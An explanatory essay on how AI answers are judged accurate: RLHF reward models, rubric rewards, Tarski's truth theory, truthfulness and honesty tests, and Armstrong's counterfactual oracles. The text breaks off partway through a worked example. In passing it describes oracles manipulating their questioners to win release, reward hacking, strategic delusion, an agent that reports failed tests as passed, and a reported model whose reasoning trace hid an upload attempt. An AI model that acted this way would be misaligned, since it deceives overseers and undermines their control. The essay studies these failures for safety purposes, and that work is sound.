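# Human judges as the measure of truth in AI answers

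## Oracles, judges and the missing answer key

An AI that answers questions is only as useful as its answers are accurate, so someone or something has to decide which answers are accurate. In most current systems people do this, directly or indirectly. They read answers and say which they accept or prefer, and developers use these judgments to grade and train the AI. AI safety researchers met the same problem earlier, in work on a hypothetical machine they called an oracle.

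### What an oracle is

An oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its first long treatment, and *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name. The idea was attractive for safety reasons. A superintelligent system (one well beyond human ability) would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed, and nobody had a general solution to that problem. The paper examines the narrower plan of limiting such a system to answering questions. It covers how to isolate the system physically ("boxing"), how it might manipulate its questioners, which questions are safe to ask, and how anyone might measure its accuracy.

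The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because people act on what they read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a modern relative of the oracle called Scientist AI, concedes that even a pure question-answerer affects its environment indirectly. It also raises performative prediction, where a forecast changes the odds of the event it describes. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail by Friday, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The outcome then partly depends on the answer, which makes it harder to judge the answer by comparing it with the outcome.

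Scientist AI is probably the closest current proposal to the 2012 idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes its core as a predictor that takes a query and a statement and returns only the probability that the statement is true.

A chat assistant that returns only text fits the definition of an oracle well enough, and people often use such assistants as oracles. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts 49% of messages under "asking", 40% under "doing" and 11% under "expressing", on data up to mid-2025. OpenAI defines asking as seeking information or clarification, and doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people are more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as outside work. These categories record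 what the user wanted, though. A request to draft a letter counts as doing but still gets only text back, so the assistant remains an oracle unless it can also send the letter.

Research tools, which search the web and write up what they find, are a mixed case. They give the user an answer, as an oracle does, but they also run searches and open pages to produce it. Agents that run code, change files or buy things are not oracles. An oracle produces only a claim, but people can directly observe some of what an agent does, such as whether its program runs or crashes.

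### Training by reward

A chat assistant is a language model, an AI that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After first training the model on a very large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. This pushes the model towards whatever the reward tracks, so training favours true outputs only to the extent that the reward does.

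The simplest source for the number is a person who rates every output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that human ratings cost money and that developers want to rely on fewer of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces this cost by having a second model do most of the rating. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, describes the procedure in three steps.

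Evaluators in the Reddit project saw pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the comparison method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

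A model learns to predict their choices. This reward model takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people choose $y_1$ is 50%. It rises to about 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and to about 95% when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

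Developers then train the AI to score well with that model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels at all. InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm pushed towards higher scores. The quantity it maximised (leaving out an optional extra term) was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term charges the model for producing answers that its earlier self would have found very unlikely. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model that trains hard against it can drift towards odd outputs that it overrates.

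This worked in the sense that the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which is evidence that human feedback can make a model more accurate. But the people judging such tasks have the relevant text in front of them, which is close to the best position a judge can be in.

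The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. This means there is no score above which an answer is true. Lambert likewise points out that in the data, the answer people choose is often better than the alternatives shown but still incorrect, and sometimes every option is wrong.

The contractors' instructions matter too. Where the criteria conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they had the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, on the ground that this is what they really cared about. So InstructGPT trained on one standard and sat its exam under another. (The contractors were not unanimous either. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time, so it did roughly as well as a fellow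 contractor would have done. Neither figure is a rate of being right.)

### The missing answer key

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others in use. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubrics, someone lists explicit criteria for a good answer, another AI checks them one at a time, and the results add up to a reward.

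A program can mark some answers without a human judge's opinion, and developers have relied heavily on this for mathematics and code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, concludes that verifiable rewards work well where ground-truth answers exist but fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, because no program can check those answers.

Rubrics can also be used for open-ended questions, in medicine and science for example, but they do not supply the missing answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls rubric rewards proxies, and its experimental design shows why the problem is hard to escape. One AI marks answers during training, and a panel of three stronger AI judges later marks the same answers on the same rubrics. When the first AI accepted something that the panel rejects, the researchers count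 this as a failure of the first AI. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it treats the panel's judgment as the truth, so it would miss a mistake that all the judges share.

So the central difficulty is this: training rewards what somebody can measure, and for the questions worth asking, nobody holds the answer key. A developer can easily mark an oracle on questions that people have already settled. But the point of having an oracle is the remaining questions, such as whether a new compound will damage the liver, or whether a 200-page contract has a hole in it. For those, a developer can let a person judge the answers, or can train on settled questions and hope that the accuracy carries over. (Some unsettled questions do settle themselves later, when a forecast comes due. Many don't, or not in time to be of use.)

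Lambert uses two poems about an optimistic goldfish to show where preference is the natural standard. There is no fact about which poem is better, so asking people is reasonable. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer that anyone can look up. The hard questions for an oracle have a right answer, like the question about the president, but can only be graded by someone's opinion, like the poems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF both powerful and fragile because its reward comes from human judgment or a learned stand-in for it. The fragility seems worst on these hard questions, because nothing later corrects a wrong verdict.

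### Four answers to one question

"The right answer" can mean more than one thing. Suppose someone asks an oracle what year a village bridge opened.

- The ground truth, the fact of the matter, is 1874. That is when the first carts crossed, but no record of it survives.
- The reference answer, the one on file as correct, is 1878. Whoever compiled the file copied the year from a plaque, and the plaque commemorates a repair.
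- The AI's belief is 1871. Most of the texts in its training data give the year when building began, and so this is the year to which it assigns the highest probability.
- The judge's belief is 1884, from a guidebook that the judge half remembers.

The year the oracle prints depends on which year has earned reward in training. Marking against the file rewards 1878, and a judge who goes by memory rewards 1884. No available marking scheme rewards 1874, because nobody can look it up. If the AI reported its best guess, it would say 1871, which neither marker rewards.

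*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives exact definitions for two of the possible replies. An answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of the thing asked about (1874). It is honest if it is the most probable value under the AI's own model of the world (1871). An AI can therefore be honest however little it knows, but it needs knowledge to be truthful. The distinction also affects training, because a reward for true answers would reinforce 1874 even when the AI's own model gave it no good reason to choose that answer.

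The same work proves a more encouraging result, that a sufficiently capable AI with enough knowledge of its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. If that carries over to real systems, the gap between 1871 and 1874 should shrink as AIs improve. But there is no similar reason to expect the judge to move away from 1884. For very capable oracles, then, the main concern is the gap between what the AI believes and what the judge believes.

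The obvious remedy would be to reward the AI for reporting its belief, but nobody can read that off directly. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this when they set out to measure honesty. They would have had to compare InstructGPT's output with its belief, and they had no way to infer the belief from what they called a big black box. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting invented facts and by using TruthfulQA, a public set of test questions, and they granted that this catches only a small part of what truthfulness means. (The word "honest" is not stable across the field. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses it for probabilities that are calibrated and fair, and that no preference about the consequences has influenced. The commoner meaning is just saying what one believes.)

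When developers have no answer key and can't see what the AI believes, they rely on a person in one of three ways. The person can mark the answer themselves, as contractors did for InstructGPT. They can take a test on what they understood from the answer, as in Stuart Armstrong's truth channel, where one AI has to pass facts to another through a human. Or they can judge a debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge knows less than either of them.

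## Deciding what counts as an accurate answer

Before a person can mark an oracle's answers, they need an accuracy criterion, the rule that decides which answers count as accurate. *Thinking inside the box* calls for "informative accuracy" rather than strict truth, because an oracle can give strictly true answers that are no use to anyone.

### Informative accuracy

In the paper's example, the oracle answers a question about an election with a list of atoms. Ballots and candidates are made of atoms, so a long enough list of correct entries does determine who won, but no voter could work out the winner's name from it.

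An oracle could also reply "undetermined" to every question, and it would get full marks under a marking scheme that only penalises false statements. On strict grounds the reply is hard to fault, because ordinary language nearly always leaves something open. For example, "Who will win?" could mean who gets the most votes, who gets the most seats, or who takes office once the courts have ruled.

The same gap shows up in the logical definition of a truthful system that Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give:

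$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

For every statement $S$, if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true. A system that states nothing satisfies this perfectly. So they want developers to raise two probabilities at once: that whatever the AI states is true, and that the AI would state a given truth if someone asked about it. The "undetermined" oracle does perfectly on the first and scores zero on the second. (The list of atoms is harder to catch this way, since it does imply the winner's name.)

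Requiring a plain yes or no rules out the list of atoms and the "undetermined" reply, but loaded questions are still a problem. If a hospital never falsified its records, either answer to "Has the hospital stopped falsifying its records?" suggests that it once did. A pedantic marker could defend "no" as true, since the hospital has not stopped doing anything, but the reader would still be left with a false belief.

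In all of these cases, the problem is how the answer affects the reader. Whether an answer is informative depends on who is reading it, what they already know and why they asked. So even with a perfect theory of truth, judging informative accuracy would still partly require someone who understands people.

The 2012 paper concludes that handing that part to a separate AI would add no security. In this setup, the oracle would produce its strictly true but unreadable answer, and an interpreter AI would turn it into a few sentences for humans. The interpreter has to choose a few truths out of an enormous number, and it can mislead by choosing badly even if every sentence it writes is true. It therefore needs the same standard that the oracle lacked, and anyone who could specify that standard for the interpreter could have specified it for the oracle.

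Asking for a probability partly solves these problems. An oracle that has to put a number on "the Greens will hold the most seats on 1 June" can't answer by talking about atoms. Instead of "undetermined", it has to say something like 50%, which a developer can penalise when a better forecast was possible. Proper scoring rules do this by giving a forecaster its best average score when it reports the probability it really expects. The hospital question also becomes manageable, because the asker can first request the probability that the hospital ever falsified records. But someone still has to define the event exactly and rule on whether it happened. Much of what people want from an oracle is also explanation or advice, and a single probability is a poor substitute for either.

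### What a formal theory of truth supplies

A definition of truth precise enough to mark answers against would help. In a sense, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave one in 1933, for formal languages such as those of logic and mathematics. *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (Tarski, 1944) later explained the definition with very little notation.

Tarski starts from a test that any definition of "true" has to pass. For every sentence of the language, the definition must imply an equivalence of this form:

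> "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The left side names a sentence and the right side uses it. Each equivalence defines truth for one sentence. A full definition must imply all of these equivalences, and there are usually infinitely many.

Tarski defines truth by starting with parts of sentences. "$x$ is greater than $y$" is neither true nor false, but some pairs of numbers satisfy it (5 and 3 do, but 3 and 5 don't). The definition lists what satisfies the simplest expressions, then gives a rule for each way of combining them. For instance, objects satisfy "$A$ and $B$" if they satisfy both $A$ and $B$. A complete sentence has no blanks left to fill, so it is either satisfied by everything, which makes it true, or by nothing, which makes it false.

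The liar paradox creates a problem for Tarski's test. If a language can name its own sentences and contains the word "true" for them, someone can write a sentence $s$ that reads "$s$ is not true". Under Tarski's test, $s$ is true if and only if $s$ is not true, which is a contradiction. Avoiding it requires giving up either ordinary logic or the assumption that the language can contain its own truth predicate. Tarski keeps ordinary logic and concludes that the language cannot contain its own truth predicate.

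The definition of truth for one language (the object language) therefore has to be given in a second language, the metalanguage, which must have what Tarski calls an "essentially richer" logic. Otherwise, someone can usually translate the metalanguage into the object language and recreate the liar paradox there. Defining truth for the metalanguage then takes a third language, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* notes that even set theory, the usual standard of correctness for mathematics, cannot define truth for its own sentences.

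For an oracle's developer, this means that no formal language of this kind can contain both every answer and a complete definition of which answers are true. This limit is probably not the main problem in practice, because the developer can always define truth for the answers in a stronger language. A bigger obstacle is that a definition of truth does not provide a way to find out what is true. Under Tarski's test, the answer "The bridge opened in 1874" about the village bridge is true if, and only if, the bridge opened in 1874. That is correct, but the marker still needs the missing archive to check the date.

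Tarski acknowledges that his definition of truth implies nothing about when anyone may assert a sentence such as "snow is white". It also provides no universal criterion of truth, and he accepts the general belief that nobody will ever find one. Even in most of mathematics, some true sentences have no proof, so a machine that accepts only proved statements would reject some true ones.

Tarski's method is even harder to apply to ordinary language, because it requires an exactly specified structure, which English lacks. At best, we can replace a piece of English with an exact language that differs from it as little as possible. This loses little of the meaning of "Is 2027 a prime number?" but a great deal of the meaning of "Is the new manager any good?"

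In some small cases, a definition of truth also provides a way to mark answers. One of Tarski's 1933 examples covers a language with finitely many sentences, and the definition just lists the true ones. The list can serve as an answer key, but whoever writes it has to know the answers already. Elementary statements about the real numbers are a more useful case, because Tarski also found an algorithm that sorts the true ones from the false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

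The theory at least defines what a judge is aiming at, and people seem to share that aim. Tarski reports a survey in which only 15% of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. If that result is typical, two judges who disagree about an answer seldom disagree about what truth is.

### Three working standards

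People who have to mark answers today use something more modest than a theory of truth. TruthfulQA, the 2021 question set that Ouyang and colleagues used on InstructGPT, takes literal truth about the real world as its standard. A claim that holds only within a tradition or belief system counts as false. So it is wrong to say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, however well known the saying is. Evans and colleagues use the same superstition as an example of a falsehood that GPT-3 repeats because people do. A non-committal reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately, which is a direct patch for the "undetermined" oracle. The standard is workable because the set's creators chose questions whose answers they could write down. (Expert answer keys contain errors as well.)

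*Truthful AI* proposes a standard for AI statements in general, including those that have no answer key. It asks AIs to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which, unlike a standard of literal truth, allows for what evaluators and AIs can't know. Evaluators don't always know which statements are false, so they look for ones that are unacceptably likely to be false. The threshold varies with the setting, and a statement that is more likely true than not can still fail if it sounded much more certain than that. Whatever its reasons for making the statement, the AI is at fault only if it could feasibly have spotted the problem. That depends on the information it had, how well AIs of its time understand the topic, and how strict the standards in that field are.

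An oracle that answers the bridge question with "probably 1871" because most of its texts give that year has made a false statement, but not a negligent one. The same answer would be negligent if a digitised parish diary had recorded the first carts in 1874 and other AIs of the day had found the diary. Evans and colleagues intend the standard to get stricter in this way as AIs improve. The standard also requires evaluators who in general understand any important topic at least as well as the AI does, but a very capable oracle is meant to understand more than they do. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

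Honesty tests avoid the need for ground truth by comparing the AI's claim with the AI's own judgment. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define the failure they are looking for, an "honesty bug", as follows:

$$\mathrm{HB}(x,y,j)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad F(x)=1 \ \text{ and }\ \exists p:\ S(j_p,p)\neq S(y,p)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the output and $j_p$ is the AI's judgment about a proposition $p$ at the moment it makes its claim. $F(x)=1$ means that the task calls for faithful reporting, which a bluffing game does not. $S$ is 1 if the AI affirms $p$ and 0 if it denies $p$. So there is a bug when the AI says the opposite of what it judges to be true. In the paper's example, an agent notes that one software test failed and then reports that all tests passed.

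An AI that cites a nonexistent book it sincerely believes is real would pass, as it should in a test of honesty. The definition also leaves out implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence, so the list of atoms would pass, as would an AI that states as certain something it thinks is only slightly more likely than not.

Testers also have to find out what the AI judged. Xiao and colleagues would look first at its thinking trace, the reasoning text it writes before answering, but this assumes that the trace reflects its real judgment. They cite a report from the AI company Cohere in which a model's trace described responding without any tools while the model tried to upload something to an outside server. Without a usable trace, testers can ask follow-up questions, much as an existing benchmark, MASK, draws out a model's beliefs and compares them with what it says under pressure.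 But a later answer may reflect a change of mind. If the evidence is too weak, the verdict is "inconclusive", which seems the right policy but could leave many answers unmarked. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no error rates, so it is hard to say how well such tests would work.

Evans and colleagues have a different objection to relying on honesty alone. Suppose training rewards an AI for making a certain false statement and also for saying only what it believes. The AI can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion, and it is their main reason for preferring a truth standard, along with the difficulty of saying what an AI believes. It seems a good reason not to use honesty as the only criterion, but a weaker reason to do without honesty tests, since these can catch an AI saying something it judges false even when nobody else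 knows the answer.

### Whose authority makes a verdict count

Each of these standards needs something to check the answer against, a problem software engineers have thought about for longer than AI safety researchers have. They use the word "oracle" in nearly the opposite sense from AI safety researchers, since a test oracle decides whether a program's output is correct. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes, acts as or checks a test oracle. For each study, they ask what could be cited to defend the verdict.

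Their running example is a function that says whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900 it returns "false", and something has to rule that this is correct. The ruling could rest on:

- a written description of the rule (the main authority in 35 of the studies)
- the program's existing code or tests (17)
- the language model's own knowledge (17)
- criteria that a person supplies for the occasion (7)
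- a separate program that does the same job (5)
- an earlier version of the same program (2)
- obvious signs of trouble such as a crash (the main authority in none)

The verdict may look the same in every case, but it is more defensible in some cases than in others. A software test that takes its expected answer from the current code will detect later changes to the code, but never a mistake that is already there. A developer who filled gaps in an oracle's answer key with the oracle's own earlier answers would have the same problem.

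Mughal and Bilal separate the question of what counts as accurate from the question of how the verdict is reached. A language model can judge the output from a written rule or from memory, and so can a person. Eleven of the studies used human review, but the main authority lay with criteria supplied by a person in only one of them, and with a written description in seven. Readers who know only that a human checked an answer therefore know little about the standard used. The verdict takes its authority from the judge's source, which might be a county archive or a guidebook, and that authority is weaker if the judge only half remembers the source.

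(Their ranking of sources is a conceptual argument and doesn't come from measured error rates. They accept that a bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.)

### Vague, contested and value-laden questions

The questions discussed so far have a right answer, even if nobody can find it, but on some questions competent judges will disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

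Vagueness is the mildest form of the problem. Suppose an oracle says a delivery will come "around 2pm". If it comes at 2.05, every judge will call the answer accurate, and if it comes at 4.30, none will. If it comes at 2.25, they will split, and investigating the delivery further can't help because they already know exactly when it came. Adding a probability doesn't help either, since "80% likely to come around 2pm" is just as vague about what counts as "around". The developer can replace the phrase with "between 1.45 and 2.15", which follows Tarski's remedy of using a more exact language. Judges will then agree, but they will have to count a delivery at 2.16 as a failure.

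Contested factual questions are harder to judge. Evans and colleagues distinguish them from questions that are merely uncertain, such as what the weather will be on a given day next year. Evaluators can estimate a sensible probability for that from past years and compare the AI's claim with it. But they have no agreed way to estimate even a probability for the effect of minimum wages on unemployment, and informed people confidently hold opposite views without any obvious error. The question presumably has a true answer, but no judge is in a position to hold the AI to it.

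They suggest marking such answers on confidence. The flat claim that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would count as negligent. An answer would pass if it said that a high minimum wage doesn't seem to reduce employment in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently. Putting a number on a claim isn't enough to make it cautious. Someone who says God is exactly 72% likely to exist, all evidence considered, is still overconfident.

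The rule deliberately allows unorthodox views, since today's consensus may be wrong, but it also allows a suitably hedged claim that the Earth is flat. So on contested questions it separates careful answers from brash ones much better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI trained on it would have an incentive to hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems that use fewer. That may be true, but a judge instructed to reward caution would still reward it. Their better reply is that related questions are often easy to judge. For example, an oracle can report what surveys of economists have found, and a judge can check that. The oracle might still choose its surveys selectively, so the user would have to ask further questions.

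With value-laden questions, finding out more facts may not bring judges together at all. Imagine that everyone came to agree that a particular rise in the minimum wage would give 100,000 people higher pay and cost 5,000 people their jobs. "Should the government do it?" would still divide them, because they weigh the gains and losses differently. A judge who marks "yes" as accurate is reporting their own weights, and a majority of judges reports the weights of whoever the developer hired. It would be a mistake to treat the minority's verdicts as noise and average them away. (Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors may have been of this kind.)

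A developer can split the question. Judges can mark the claims about pay and jobs for accuracy, and they can check whether a conditional such as "if you care mainly about the lowest-paid who keep their jobs, this favours the rise" is a sound inference. The person asking still decides what should be done. Many users will find this annoying, and an oracle rewarded for pleasing judges will be under some pressure to tell them what they want to hear.

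### One question under four criteria

Even an everyday factual question can have different answers depending on what counts as accurate. Suppose a woman with migraines asks an oracle, "Does this drug help?" The drug, invented for this example, stops migraines completely in one patient in twenty and does nothing for anyone else. The patients it helps all share a gene variant that nobody has identified. In the only trial, which had 400 patients, those on the drug averaged 3.8 attacks a month and those on a dummy pill averaged 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most specialists, going by what their own patients tell them, think the drug works for most people. The woman doesn't have the variant, and the drug would cost her £90 a month.

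Each criterion turns her question into a different one:

- *Literal truth:* does the drug prevent migraines in anybody?
- *Best available evidence:* what does the trial support?
- *Expert agreement:* what do most specialists think?
- *Usefulness to the asker:* will she decide well after reading the answer?

Four possible answers then get these marks:

| Answer | Literal truth | Best evidence | Expert agreement | Usefulness to her |
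|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it helps some people." | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| "It helps most people who take it." | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| "Nobody has shown that it does." | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| "No." | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The first answer is true by luck, since nothing in the trial supports it, and it would probably lead her to spend the money for nothing. "No" is false and overstates the trial, which neither found an effect nor ruled one out, but it saves her £90 a month. "Nobody has shown that it does" is the best answer, but a panel of specialists would mark it wrong.

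If the developer only tells judges to reward accurate answers, each judge will use their own criterion, and two careful judges can give the same answer opposite marks. Written instructions would fix that, but they can't make every criterion usable. No judge could fill in the literal-truth column, because the literal truth depends on a gene variant that nobody knows about. A judge can look up the evidence and expert opinion, but in this case they conflict.

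## Formal questions that a machine can mark

The migraine question needs a judge because "help" has no exact meaning. Suppose the woman instead asks how many attacks she will enter in her diary app in June if she starts the drug on 1 June. On 1 July a program can count the entries and mark the forecast without any medical judgment. A question and scoring rule this exact make up a formal specification. People still have to judge whether diary entries are a fair measure of help, since a drug that made her too drowsy to keep the diary would look like a success. But they make that judgment before the oracle answers, so a persuasive answer can't sway it.

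### Getting one bit out of an optimiser

Stuart Armstrong's *Optimiser to Oracle* (2015) starts with an AI that isn't an oracle at all. Its designers hand it a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, and it picks whichever output it expects to lead to the highest number. The post shows how to make such an optimiser answer one kind of question: does an event $X$ raise the expected value of a utility function $v$ by more than some amount $c$? In symbols, the question is whether

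$$\mathbb{E}(v \mid X=1) - \mathbb{E}(v \mid X=0) > c$$

where $X$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, $X$ could be a town opening a new bus route on 1 June, and $v$ could be the number of shops registered on its high street a year later. With $c=2$, the question is whether the route would add more than two shops.

The AI is in a sealed box and can output only a single bit, $Y$. Armstrong also assumes that the designers have ruled out acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate strike bargains by predicting each other. If a random process $Z$ then comes out as 1, a device erases $Y$ before anyone can record it. If $Z=0$, people read $Y$, and the designers make this outcome almost certain.

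If they gave the AI plain $v$ to maximise, it would choose $Y$ for its effect on the readers, perhaps to prompt them to open more shops. So they replace $v$ with an altered function, $v^{\#}$:

1. They make $v^{\#}$ indifferent to worlds where $Z=0$. The simplest way is to value all those worlds at zero, so that the AI gains nothing by influencing its readers.
2. If $X$ and $Y$ differ, they give that world the value it would have had with $X$ set to match $Y$. For the purposes of $v^{\#}$, the output now settles whether the bus route opens.
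3. They subtract a penalty of $c$ if $Y=1$.

The use of indifference goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Making the AI indifferent is meant to remove its reason to do so.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the small chance that $Z=1$. The AI expects $\varepsilon\,(\mathbb{E}(v \mid X=1) - c)$ from outputting 1 and $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(v \mid X=0)$ from outputting 0. Both contain the factor $\varepsilon$, so its size doesn't affect which is larger. Leaving ties aside, the AI therefore outputs 1 exactly when it estimates that $\mathbb{E}(v \mid X=1) - \mathbb{E}(v \mid X=0)$ exceeds $c$. It behaves as if $Z=1$ and nobody will ever see its output, even though $Z$ is nearly always 0 and people read the bit.

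(One sentence in the post has the AI acting as if $Z=0$, which is a slip. In the simple construction above, the designers also have to charge the penalty only in worlds where $Z=1$. If they charged it everywhere it would swamp $v$, which counts only in the rare erased cases.)

Suppose the AI predicts 12 shops with the bus route and 9 without it. At $c=2$, outputting 1 is worth $12-2=10$ and outputting 0 is worth 9, so it outputs 1. At $c=4$, outputting 1 is worth only 8, so it outputs 0. The readers now know that the AI estimates the effect at between two and four shops, and they could narrow this range by running it again with other values of $c$.

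The method gets an AI's estimate, which may be wrong, although Armstrong describes the advantage as getting the truth out of an AI without having to define "truth". An AI that expects the route to add three shops will output 1 at $c=2$ even if the route would add only one. Similarly, in the village bridge example, the AI's best guess is 1871 but the true date is 1874. A reliable way to get the AI's best guess would still be very valuable. But the method needs an AI that will maximise any function its designers give it, and a finished language model has no obvious place to insert $v^{\#}$.

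The designers also need $v$ and $X$ before they start. They don't have to understand how $v$ works, because the procedure only alters the values it assigns, but $v$ has to track what they're asking about. If the register counts shell companies with a high-street address as shops, so will the AI. They have to be careful with $X$ too. A town is probably more likely to open a bus route when its high street is already recovering, so towns with new routes would have more shops even if the routes had no effect. The altered function is defined as if the output set $X$, which suggests a question about cause and effect, but the formula alone can also be read as a question about correlation.

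### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, keep the idea of erasing the output but replace the utility function with a reward for accurate forecasts. They assume that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. If the designers always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, and gave no reward for what followed, it would gain nothing from manipulating people or from answering well.

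Their solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote. With some small probability an erasure event, $E$, takes place. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a scoring rule. $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because there are readers only when the reward is zero. The oracle does best by writing every answer for the automatic marker.

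$S$ should be a proper scoring rule, and the standard example is squared error, $S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$. To see why the oracle does best by reporting what it expects, let $m = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects given that nobody reads its answer. Writing $F-o$ as $(F-m)+(m-o)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-o)^2 \mid E\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(F-m)^2 \mid E\big] + 2(m-o)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F-m \mid E\big] + (m-o)^2$$

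The middle term is zero because $m$ is the average of $F$, so $F-m$ averages zero. The first term doesn't contain $o$, so the oracle can't change it. That leaves $(m-o)^2$, which is smallest when $o=m$.

The erasure is essential to this proof because it keeps $m$ fixed while the oracle chooses $o$. If people could read the answer, they might act on it, and $F$ might then depend on $o$.

Some natural-looking rules aren't proper in this sense. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of no attacks next month and a 40% chance of ten, so the expected number is four. Under squared error, the average penalty is 24 for answering "four" and 40 for answering "none". If the penalty is the size of the error instead, the averages are 4.8 and 4. The oracle would then answer "none", and a reader who took that as the expected number would be badly misled.

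Squared error belongs to a large family of proper scoring rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex curve $g$ (one that always bends upwards) and set

$$S(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$$

The average score is $g(o) + (m-o)\,g'(o)$, the height at $m$ of the tangent to the curve at $o$. The tangent lies below the curve except at $o$, so the average score is highest when $o=m$. Choosing $g(o)=o^2$ gives squared error, apart from an $F^2$ term that the oracle can't influence.

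All this depends on having an outcome to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if, after an answer is erased, someone tries the treatment and records the result. The quality of the answers people read therefore depends on how well the erased ones are marked.

Each erasure also leaves the users without an answer. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's reply. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a thousand is erased, it gets feedback once per thousand answers, although Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share an erasure by adding up their scores.

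If a question has no measurable outcome, a panel of people could answer it in the erased cases without seeing the oracle's answer. A program would then reward the oracle for giving an answer close to the panel's. This is better than having people read and mark the oracle's answer, because the oracle can't persuade them. But the standard of truth would again be human opinion, and the reward would depend heavily on how the program measured the distance between two written answers.

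### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can differ from what happens when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the difference with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the first company makes 25, the next makes 24, and so on down to 0. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the company's profit becomes the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast.

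The network trained only on the erased cases, and its error there fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not. Take a company that would make 6 if left alone. The network correctly learns to answer 6, but once people read that forecast the profit becomes

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

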